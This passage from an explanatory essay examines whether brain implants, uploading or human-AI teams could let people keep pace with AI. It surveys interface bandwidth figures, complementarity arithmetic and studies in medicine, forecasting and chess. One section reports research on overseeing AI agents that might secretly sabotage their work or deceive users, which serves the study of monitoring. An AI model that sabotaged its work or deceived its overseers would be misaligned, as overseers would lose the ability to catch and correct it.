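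Implants have only recently approached these rates. Zheng and Meister cite an implant that decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and one that decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words a minute, which works out to about 5 bits per second. Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, has exceeded 9 bits per second with a cursor, about double the previous record for a brain interface, according to the investor site Fintool. People without a disability typically manage 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Cursor scores and text scores aren't strictly comparable, because a cursor test counts choices among targets on a screen, whether or not they express anything the user wants to say. Picking one target out of 1,024, for example, counts as 10 bits.

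The implant maker Paradromics reports a much higher figure for its device, more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But that rate measures how fast the device can collect information from a brain, and a user might still have only 10 bits per second to send.

### Bostrom's reply

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the main argument against this route in *Superintelligence* (2014), before most of these measurements. The reading-group guide *SRG 4* lists his three reasons for doubting that interfaces will produce superintelligence: brain surgery is risky, existing senses are hard to beat, and the brain itself is probably the bottleneck.

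The risks of brain implants include infection, bleeding and electrodes that move out of place. A paralysed patient may reasonably accept them, but a healthy person would need a large benefit, and Bostrom thought that ordinary screens and keyboards could supply most of the benefits. The eye already sends the brain millions of bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in making sense of them. Faster data delivery would not help anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain could use the data, and that would require engineers to upgrade nearly everything that does the thinking. They would then have built something close to a human-level AI, which Bostrom saw no reason to implant.

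A simple calculation shows how little a faster channel might do. If a fraction *c* of the time spent on a task goes into typing, clicking and speaking, then even an infinitely fast link can speed up the task by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − *c*).

For someone who spends a fifth of her time entering text, that is a gain of 25 per cent. For people who supervise AI, the gain is probably much smaller. Someone using Loom, a branching interface for language models, conveys three bits by picking one of eight continuations. If each is 100 words long and she reads 250 words a minute, she needs more than three minutes to read them all, so she sends about one bit a minute, far less than she could type. Anthropic's employees similarly lack time to understand their agents' output. A brain researcher interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania points out that people can already see and read faster than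 they can understand.

Bostrom thought that using a brain-computer link to copy ideas from one brain to another was infeasible, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. Jiang makes a related argument about physical skills. A pianist's ability depends on the size of her hands, her muscles and years of correcting her own mistakes, so a copy of her brain activity would not fit someone else's body. Brain stimulation might still help a student learn faster. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could write purely factual knowledge into a brain, which would be more useful for research than copying physical skills.

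A link might do more for communication in the other direction if it detected things that people don't or can't say. Vikash Gilja, a professor at the University of California, San Diego, suggests in Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) that extra bandwidth could let someone send a mental picture. *Humanity's Next Leap* expresses a similar hope, describing an AI that writes an essay from connections between ideas that the user is only dimly aware of. Detecting what people leave unsaid could also help with alignment. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention a proposal for an AI to work out a person's goals directly from an uploaded brain, with the upload giving feedback.

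A brain contains much that its owner would not endorse. Jiang distinguishes what a device can record, what software can decode, and what the user confirms as their own message. A decoder may pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, or an impulse that they were about to suppress. As devices read more, the user has more candidates to accept or reject, which takes attention. An AI that skipped the user's confirmation would have more information about the user but would act on a guess about what they want.

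### What implants do in 2026

Neuralink's device has about a thousand electrodes on threads thinner than a hair. The electrodes record activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that plans movement, and software turns it into commands for a computer, phone or robotic arm. In January 2026 the company said 21 people had joined its trials. By the middle of the year it had reached its 26th patient, according to Basenor's *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials*, a post on a retailer's blog. One trial is for people with paralysis, and another tries to decode words for people with severe speech impairments. Neuralink is also developing an implant called Blindsight, which bypasses the eyes of blind people.

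On the last day of 2025, Musk promised that Neuralink would begin "high-volume" production of brain implants and almost fully automated surgery within the coming year, Fierce Biotech reported. The head of a competing company told The Debrief that "high-volume" realistically meant hundreds of implants a year, rising towards the low thousands. Musk also announced a new version with three times the capability and said that implants would at some point augment "intelligence and senses and bandwidth dramatically", according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin 'High-Volume' Production of Brain Implants* reports that Neuralink's stated goal is an interface to the whole brain and that the company raised another $650 million in 2025.

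Altman now has a stake in the same technology. He co-founded Merge Labs, a rival to Neuralink valued at $850 million before its full launch, according to The Debrief's *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race* (August 2025). OpenAI became its lead investor on 15 January 2026, according to the blog post *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), so Altman would profit if his 2017 prediction came true. His language has become milder since 2017. The Nation (2026) quotes him as wanting to build tools that "augment and elevate people".

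Academic researchers are also making progress. Jiang describes recent systems that decode attempted speech at high rates, and others that reconstruct the rough meaning of language that people hear or imagine. AI is important here because the raw signals are noisy, and a model that predicts which words are likely to come next can correct many errors. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* (2026), an essay on AI and neural interfaces, predicts that these interfaces will be among AI's most transformative uses within the next decade. Its examples are restoring speech, giving paralysed people control over their surroundings, and adjusting brain activity in patients for whom other treatments have failed.

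All these are restored functions. A paralysed man who controls a cursor as fast as other people use a mouse has regained something very valuable, but it only brings him level with people who were already falling behind AI. To show that an implant adds intelligence, a trial would have to find that healthy volunteers working with AI solved a hard problem better with the implant than with a keyboard. A trial that enrols people because they can't use a keyboard can't make that comparison.

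Progress on medical implants also doesn't simply translate into faster thinking. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of Paradromics accepts that input and output are not what limits people, but he still wants devices that handle far more data. One reason is that an implant has to record a lot of brain activity to find a simple intention, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. The other is that people care about experience. Zheng and Meister note that everyone with a retinal implant remained legally blind, and suggest that a computer could describe the scene aloud instead. Angle replies that nobody who can see would trade sight for narration. This is a good reason to build better implants, but it has little to do with keeping up with AI.

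### Whether the human part would still matter

The AI researcher Hugo de Garis argues that merging would be pointless even if engineers built a link that made people much more intelligent. A computer could have so much more processing power than a brain that the biological part would become insignificant, and the resulting mind would be almost the same as a purely artificial one. Kurzweil makes the same argument, even though he supports merging. He estimates that connecting brains directly to computers would keep people level with AGI for only a couple more decades.

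Growth alone could produce this result, as rough arithmetic shows. If the machine half starts out equal to the brain and its power doubles every two years, the brain supplies less than 0.1 per cent of the total after twenty years. With a doubling every three months, the brain would reach the same share in two and a half years.

But a person who does only a small share of the processing could still have a large influence. A company's director does a tiny part of its work and may still decide what it makes. Even at 10 bits per second, a person can state a goal in under a minute. The machine would then have to fill in everything left unsaid in the way that person would have wanted, which is the alignment problem. A link would not solve that problem, though it might give the machine better information about its user.

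Sotala and Yampolskiy offer a different reply to de Garis. Engineers could in principle extend a brain with artificial parts that use the same basic architecture, and these parts would gradually integrate with the brain. A person extended this way might stay roughly human and keep their values, whereas connecting to very different software might change both. The proposal avoids de Garis's objection because the added part would be human-like, but Bostrom's objection still applies. Anyone who could build a working extension of human thought could probably run it without a human attached, and would have little commercial reason to wait for someone to volunteer to be connected to it.

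### Uploading and the sped-up research team

Uploading would remove the slow biological part. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered it the most promising way to enhance people, because a mind that ran as software would need no surgery. Researchers could record everything the mind did, test changes on a copy, and restore the original if a change went wrong. The mind could also run faster on better hardware. The neuroscientist Randal Koene argued that uploading was more feasible and more reliable than building a safe AGI.

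Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had proposed uploading as a way to keep up with machines, doubted that it would work for long. Human minds evolved for life in a physical world, and AIs designed for a digital one would use it better. To stay competitive, Moravec argued, uploads would have to change themselves into something radically unlike a human being. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that many advantages of being digital depend on being easy to modify. Programmers usually design software with this in mind, but evolution did not design brains that way. (Enhanced people may also come to want different things, and competition between uploads could favour unpleasant changes, but those problems arise for other hybrids too.)

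But even a temporary advantage might be enough. If uploading came first, someone could upload a team of safety researchers and run them at a thousand times normal speed, so that they experienced about 19 years in a single week. The team could spend that time on alignment before anyone else built a dangerous AI, and might not have to choose between being careful and being quick. Moravec's objection is much weaker here, because the uploads wouldn't have to stay competitive forever. It also wouldn't matter whether the copies were conscious, or were the same people as the originals, as long as they did the research.

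The plan requires the team to be first by a wide margin. Its members would also be extraordinarily powerful, and outsiders could not easily check a decade's worth of work done in a few days. Sotala and Yampolskiy say the members would have to be extremely trustworthy. Speed would not help much with experiments that take a fixed amount of time in the physical world, though much of alignment theory needs only thought and computers.

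### Could any of this arrive before the AI?

In 2015, Sotala and Yampolskiy cited many forecasts that AGI was between twenty and a hundred years away. They considered merging one of the most promising proposals for the medium term, which was reasonable with several decades to work in. They still doubted that uploading would come before AGI. Uploading might require copying the low-level details of a brain, which would take a great deal of computing power, while an AGI could use simpler principles chosen to suit existing machines.

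The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compares uploading to enlarging a living bird until it can carry passengers, when it would be much easier to learn how flight works and build an airliner. An analogy in favour of uploading is that someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. Events have favoured Yudkowsky's view so far. Companies have built AI that contributes to major mathematical proofs and writes entire software products, and they did so without copying anyone's brain.

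The hard part of uploading is measuring the connections in one particular person's brain and knowing how each of them behaves, rather than storing the data. Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of all the roughly 100 trillion connections in a brain would take at most about 50 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that uploading research could also backfire if what it revealed about the brain helped somebody build an AGI first.

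Brain-computer links are closer than uploaded minds, since they already exist. Neuralink took about two and a half years to go from its first patient to its 26th, all of them in medical trials. These low numbers are not the main problem, because a few hundred implants would be enough to equip the researchers at a leading AI company. Before implants could help people keep up with AI, researchers would have to show that they improve a healthy person's thinking and make them safe enough for healthy people to want. Users would then need time to learn to work with them. OpenAI's target date for an AI that chooses its own research questions is March 2028. Even if OpenAI misses that date by several years, its AI will probably arrive before implants that add intelligence.

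Rapid AI progress makes the order harder to reverse. AI might also speed up neuroscience, but patients need time to heal from surgery and trials have to follow them for months or years, while a new AI model can be deployed the day it is finished. Kurzweil's two decades of parity would also shrink if AI made twenty years of progress in two. A sufficiently advanced AI might eventually work out how to upload people or enlarge their minds, but people would have to trust it with their brains. They would therefore first have to solve the problem that merging was supposed to protect them from.

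## When a person and an AI together beat the better of the two

A person and an AI together can beat the better of the two only if they make different mistakes. The person, the AI or a fixed rule must also be able to pick the right answer when they disagree. Whether the two are connected by a brain-computer link or by a screen and keyboard, a faster connection would help little if the person had nothing to add to the AI's answers.

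### The arithmetic of a gain

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer the same 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI gets 900 right and the person gets 750.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 710 | 40 | 750 |
| Person wrong | 190 | 60 | 250 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

On 60 questions the person and the AI give the same wrong answer, so choosing between them can't help. On the other 940 at least one of them is right. The complementarity ceiling, the score of a hybrid that always picks the right answer when either part has it, is therefore 94 per cent. That is four points above the AI alone, because the person alone gets 40 of the questions right.

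In practice, nobody knows in advance which 40 these are. The two answers differ on 230 questions, and the AI is right on 190 of those. Suppose the person has the final word and rightly overrules the AI on 20 of the 40. The hybrid gains nothing if the person also wrongly overrules 20 of the AI's 190 correct answers, about 10.5 per cent. To beat the AI, the hybrid has to resolve more than 190 of the 230 disagreements correctly, about 83 per cent. Tossing a coin for each would resolve about 115 correctly and reduce the total number of correct answers to about 825.

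Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give the general form. Their "opportunity", Ω, is the share of questions that only the person gets right, and their "risk", R, is the share that only the AI gets right. The ceiling lies Ω above the AI's score and R above the person's, so the largest possible gain over the better part is

min(Ω, R),

meaning whichever is smaller. In the example Ω is 0.04 and R is 0.19. Since Ω can't exceed the AI's error rate, an AI that is right 99 per cent of the time leaves at most one point to gain, however good the person is. Chess players met this limit as their programs improved.

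The opportunity also depends on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap. If *p*<sub>h</sub> is the person's error rate, *p*<sub>a</sub> the AI's, and ρ the correlation between their errors, the share of questions that both get wrong is

*p*<sub>h</sub>*p*<sub>a</sub> + ρ √(*p*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>h</sub>) *p*<sub>a</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>)),

and the ceiling is one minus that. In the example ρ is about 0.27. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 25 questions and the ceiling would rise to 97.5 per cent. At a correlation of about 0.58, the person would be wrong every time the AI was, and would have nothing to offer.

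### What the 2026 proofs establish

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out exactly when a hybrid beats both its parts. They describe each case with three digits, using 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The digits stand for the person's own judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision, in that order. Pr(101) is thus the share of cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final decision was right. If the final decision always follows an answer that both parts share, the hybrid beats both exactly when

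Pr(101) > Pr(010) and Pr(011) > Pr(100).

For the pair to beat both the person and the AI, decisions that side with the person against the AI must be right more often than wrong, and so must decisions that side with the AI against the person. When the AI is more accurate than the person, only the first condition needs checking. The example above just fails this condition, because it has 20 good corrections and 20 bad ones.

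People sometimes abandon an answer that they and the AI share. Campagner and colleagues cover this with a more general condition, in which both Pr(101) − Pr(010) and Pr(011) − Pr(100) must be greater than Pr(110) − Pr(001), which measures the net harm from abandoning shared answers.

These results specify what a successful hybrid must achieve without showing how to achieve it, but they do rule out some easy solutions. Campagner and colleagues build on a theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, who showed that a rule generally can't produce synergy if it considers only the overall accuracy of the person and the AI. It needs some information about the case at hand.

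Campagner and colleagues then applied their conditions to seven medical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis alone, saw an AI's answer, and then made a final decision. Five of the seven AIs were simulated.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Gut bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflamed small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
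| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% |

The hybrid beat both the clinicians and the AI in three tasks, and in all three the clinicians alone had been at least slightly better than the AI. In the other four, clinicians who were wrong rejected correct advice more often than they took it, and they would have done better by deferring more. When radiologists misread a knee scan and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer in 238 of 284 cases. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI in only 21 of 223 cases. Campagner and colleagues call these four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI can make people less ready to correct it, but their own counts suggest that the cause was clinicians' reluctance to defer.

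Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derive a limit for rules that see only the two answers and how confident each side is. Above some threshold ρ\* for the correlation between errors, no such rule can beat the better part. The disagreements that remain are mostly cases in which both sides are unsure, so their confidence gives no clue about who is right. If both have the same accuracy *a*, and *a* is close to one half, then

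ρ\* ≈ *a*.

Two partners who are barely better than guessing can therefore gain only if their errors have a correlation below about 0.5. The paper also applies this formula to partners who are right 80 per cent of the time, but it doesn't hold that far from 50 per cent. For equal partners, the fuller formula behind it reduces to *a*²/(1 − *a*), which gives an impossible threshold of 3.2 at that accuracy, since no correlation can exceed 1. For skilled partners, the threshold also depends on *d*, a measure of how well each one's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

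Real data supported the general idea. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition program. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 per cent on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3 per cent, which could be chance. The limit doesn't apply to conversations in which the partners work out an answer that neither started with, as in Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis.

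### Why not simply copy the AI?

The best way of running a hybrid is never worse than the AI alone if the person's time is free, though other ways can be. The person can always copy the AI's answer, and Guo and colleagues note that a rule that always takes the more accurate partner's answer does exactly as well as that partner.

But people don't necessarily run hybrids in the best way. To copy the AI at the right times, a person has to know which kinds of question it answers more accurately. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that measuring whether a partnership helps requires the correct answers, which nobody has when the decision is made. A doctor can look at the AI's past record, but an update to the model or a different mix of patients may make that record a poor guide.

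The person must also be willing to copy the AI. The radiologists with the knee scans saw the AI's answer each time but mostly kept their own. Even people who try to copy it may not succeed. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a small forecasting experiment, identified 24 people who mostly adopted a language model's answer with little reasoning of their own. Their error was still nearly twice the average error of the models working alone.

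A person who copies every answer the AI gives will do no worse than the AI, but also no better. To improve on the AI, the person must sometimes depart from its answers, and then they may do worse. Copying is also useless as a hedge, because a person who copies everything will copy an AI that is pursuing the wrong goals.

### The experiments up to 2023

The standard baseline is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the review that introduced the distinction between augmentation and synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues went through 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 measured effects. The review put the effects on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations.

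| Comparison | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Hybrid against the better part | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| … where people were stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| … where the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| … when deciding between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| … when creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

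On average, the hybrids did better than the person alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI. Neither explanations of the AI's advice nor displays of its confidence made a reliable difference, although researchers had given both a lot of attention.

Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered much more. The review illustrates this with one research group's experiments on two tasks, which used the same pool of participants, the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the hybrid 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the hybrid 90 per cent, which was better than either alone.

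The two tasks may have offered about the same room for improvement. If the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 88 per cent accuracy on the hotel reviews and 95 per cent on the birds, 14 or 15 points above the better of the two alone. The tasks differed in how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. People who can barely recognise a fake review also struggle to tell when the AI has misjudged one.

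The result for creative work is more encouraging but much less certain. It rests on only 34 effects, and the true effect could be zero, although the difference from the result for decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative tasks divide up more naturally, since a person can supply the idea for a picture or a report while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each answered the whole question, and then the person chose. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, which is too few to rely on their average gain of 0.22.

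The review covers studies only up to June 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT appeared. AI has since become the stronger partner in many more tasks, and the review's results suggest that this should make losses, where the pair does worse than the better of the two alone, more common. *AutoAnalysis*, the same group's later pooling of experiments with generative AI, found a slightly larger average loss. The review also left out tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, so it provides little evidence about joint research on problems that neither could solve separately.

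In October 2026, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, announced a reanalysis that described the verdict on human–AI teams as "overly pessimistic". Learning could well matter, since someone who works with the same AI for months has far more chance to find out where it goes wrong than a volunteer in a single session. But that knowledge goes out of date when a new model replaces the AI.

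### Two tests on safety tasks

Two related studies in 2026 looked for gains from combining people and AI on the kind of judgement people need to oversee AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions covering specialist knowledge, fact-checking, long documents and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the study used its most common answer. More than 420 members of the public also answered, with three to five people per question.

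On the 952 questions in the final test, the AI was right on 68.9 per cent and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. Xu and colleagues tried several rules that used the people's answer when the AI's answer seemed uncertain. The best rules scored 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 per cent of questions, so a rule that always chose the correct answer when either had it could have gained about nine points.

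The rules did not identify those questions because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance. The rules therefore defaulted to the AI's answer at least 93 per cent of the time. A study of this size had only about a 5 per cent chance of detecting a gain as small as 0.4 points, so the true gain could easily be zero. Experts might have added more than members of the public did, especially on the hardest science questions.

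People and the AI had different strengths that a better rule could exploit. In records of AI agents that might be secretly sabotaging their work, people noticed warning signs that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI found sabotage hidden among routine operations. Xu and colleagues also had the AI split hard questions into parts and pass the parts it was unsure of to people. This helped with long documents but not with detecting deception, because the AI split up the wrong thing. For example, given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be deceiving the user, it produced questions about gardening rather than about the possible deception.

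Shi and colleagues then ran a larger study of 3,957 questions from eight datasets, choosing tasks on which AI models scored below 70 per cent to leave room for people to help. Three people judged each question without help and three under each of two forms of AI assistance, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. Without help, the majority answer among the three people was right on 62.5 per cent of questions, while Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. The majority was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7 per cent of questions, and Sonnet was right and the majority wrong on 15.5 per cent. Always choosing the correct answer when either had it would therefore have scored 78 per cent, nearly 13 points above Sonnet alone.

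Almost none of this turned into a gain. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, method of adjusting confidence, and pairing of people with a model. For each combination, they chose the rule that did best on the test questions themselves, which favored the hybrids. Even so, the hybrids scored an average of 0.3 points below whichever did better alone, the people or the model. Assistance didn't solve the problem either, because raters who received it corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

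When one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet were drawn at random, the right one had the higher confidence 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For the people, whose confidence was measured by how far they agreed, the figure was 64 per cent. The answers contained the information needed to beat both Sonnet and the people, but these confidence signals were too weak to extract it.

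### Why pooled diagnoses did better

The strongest evidence that people and AIs can do better together comes from medicine. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study led by Nikolas Zöller that used 40,762 diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with known answers. The researchers combined diagnoses by medical professionals and five leading language models to simulate groups of people, groups of AIs and mixed groups. Groups of AIs outperformed 85 per cent of the human diagnosticians. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AIs, and adding even one AI to a group of people, or one person to a group of AIs, helped.

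The comparison is demanding because the hybrids beat groups of AIs as well as single ones. They did so mainly because people and AIs made different errors, and people often knew the right diagnosis when the AIs failed.

The form of the question also mattered, with the largest advantage on open-ended questions that have many possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, two people who are wrong always agree with each other. If a case has 50 equally tempting wrong diagnoses, two people who are both wrong will name the same one only 2 per cent of the time. Agreement is then strong evidence that a diagnosis is right, and a rule can use it without any information about medicine or anyone's confidence. Guo and colleagues' threshold gets stricter as the number of possible answers grows, but they studied one person with one machine, and a pair can't form a majority.

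Nobody in the simulated groups had to decide when to trust the AI, either, because a rule pooled the answers. The clinicians who read the knee scans had to make that decision themselves, and they held on to their own first answers.

The result also appears outside medicine. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites 2025 work by Abels and Lenaerts on groups of 2 to 16 members, in which mixed groups of humans and AIs beat both all-human and all-AI groups.

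The medical study is limited because its cases were written summaries rather than patients, and because a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee the right treatment. The models were also weaker than those of late 2026, and if newer models make fewer mistakes, people have fewer to correct.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is a good place to look for further gains, because people and AI are now about equally good at it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) said that AI equalled or beat top human forecasters on traditional questions.

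Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead, a gap that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. A hybrid has the most to gain when neither side is clearly better, provided the two sides make different errors. But a contest between people and AI can't show whether a mixed team would beat both.

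Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested combinations directly on 4,974 questions that had already been settled. Most of the existing forecasts came from betting markets or crowds of forecasters, and about a tenth came from statistical models. If *g* is the existing forecast and *f* the language model's, the combined forecast is

*g* + λ(*f* − *g*),

where λ is the weight on the model's disagreement. Suppose a market gives a 70 per cent chance of an interest-rate cut and the model gives 55 per cent. With a λ of 0.2, the combined forecast is 67 per cent.

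Tiwari and colleagues measure error by the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let *A* be the average of (*f* − *g*)², which measures the size of the disagreement, and let *M* be the average of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*), which is negative when the model's forecast tends to differ from *g* in the direction of the outcome. The best weight is −*M*/*A*, and it reduces the error by *M*²/*A*. If *M* is zero, using the model's forecast doesn't reduce the error, however far that forecast is from *g*.

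The best single model had an error 25 per cent higher than the existing forecasts, but combining the models with those forecasts still reduced the error by 3.35 per cent (confidence interval 1.8 to 4.9 per cent). The models helped most where few people had taken part. Their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. In a separate comparison, showing a model the existing forecast first roughly halved its potential contribution, which supports keeping judgements independent until they are combined.

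On another 1,173 questions from 2026, the gain was similar but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The models were also fairly weak and had no access to search. In this study the AI was the less accurate partner but still helped, as the less accurate surveyor did in the pooled house valuations.

In Ming's experiment, people and AI worked together rather than pooling their answers. In the main part, 78 adults in teams of three forecast live questions from the betting site Polymarket. Some teams could consult a language model, and Ming later sorted their members by how they had used it. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 25.

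| Forecasters | Number of people | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Polymarket's own odds | – | 3.5 |

The people with AI had an average error of about 13.6, barely better than people without it and far worse than the models alone. The nine who reasoned back and forth with the AI did better than any of the four models, but not quite as well as the market. They explored what might make a forecast wrong while the AI handled the parts that depended on data. They also scored higher on curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's perspectives. Among everyone who used AI, general reasoning ability didn't predict accuracy.

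Nine people are too few to settle the question, and their lead over the average model fell just short of statistical significance. Ming grouped people by how they worked only afterwards, so their way of working may not be what made them accurate. If a larger trial confirms the result, it would mean that some people working closely with an AI can do better than either would alone, but that most people given the same AI don't.

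An AI's useful partner can also be another AI, if the two make different errors. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, so adding another similar model helps little. The best groups combined accurate models that made different errors. Size alone didn't help in the Metaculus contest either, where a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the ten best. For now, people may be the better source of different errors. In Shi and colleagues' study, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Google's Gemini's. But developers can try to build models that err differently from one another, and such models could take over some of the corrections that now require a person.

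## Chess as a complete record of a hybrid's rise and decline

In chess, better programs have taken over most of the corrections that people once supplied. People have teamed up with computers in public games since 1998, and every game has a clear result. The best-known success of any hybrid came at a 2005 chess tournament, which people still cite as proof that a person with a computer beats a computer alone.

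### The tournaments, 1998 to 2017

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played six games of "advanced chess" against the grandmaster Veselin Topalov. Each player had an hour per game and used an engine, a program that searches for the best moves. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) wrote that he had wanted to create the highest level of chess ever played. A month before León he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at fast chess without computers, but this match ended in a 3–3 draw because the engines cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Since both players had engines, the match couldn't show whether either man and his engine would have beaten an engine playing alone.

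Freestyle tournaments, which began in 2004, came closer to testing this. Anybody could enter, alone or in a team, with any computers and any advice, and some entrants were engines without human help. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 event with three computers, as ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, while grandmasters are usually around 2500 or higher. Against an opponent rated *D* points higher, the standard formula gives an expected score per game of

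1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>).

Without computers, Cramton could have expected to score about one point in every 110 games against a grandmaster rated 2500. Kasparov concluded that weak players who used their computers well had beaten both strong computers and strong players who used theirs less well.

The PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament included two versions of Hydra, a purpose-built machine in Abu Dhabi that could examine about 150 million positions a second. Neither reached the quarter-finals. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. The only unaided engine among the eight lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. ChessBase inferred that a strong player with a computer generally beats far better hardware with no human help. That was probably true in 2005, but mistakes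 by Hydra's handlers contributed to its failure. The number of hybrid quarter-finalists is also weak evidence unless we know how many of the entrants were hybrids.

Arno Nickel's games against Hydra support the same conclusion. Nickel is a German grandmaster of correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, and he had other programs to help him. He beat an older version of Hydra in both games of a six-month match, then drew a third game with a newer version in December 2005. In June 2005, Hydra had beaten Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, by 5½ to ½. Nickel's best rating in ordinary chess was only 2128, so his results depended heavily on the programs and the time he had, though three games are too few to show how much.

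The advantage of hybrids then shrank. A team that relied on Hydra won the April 2006 freestyle tournament by a full point. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone finished first in a qualifying event with 112 participants. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that the machine came only sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, who had written a leading engine, won the final playing with his wife Iweta, also a strong player. Ten years later, an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best pairing of a person and an engine came third.

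### How engines took over each contribution

At first, engines had different weaknesses, so a player who ran several could learn which to trust in which kind of position. Doctors need the same skill when they decide whether to accept an AI's diagnosis. In chess, this skill lost most of its value as engines improved, because choosing between two moves rarely matters if both lead to a draw.

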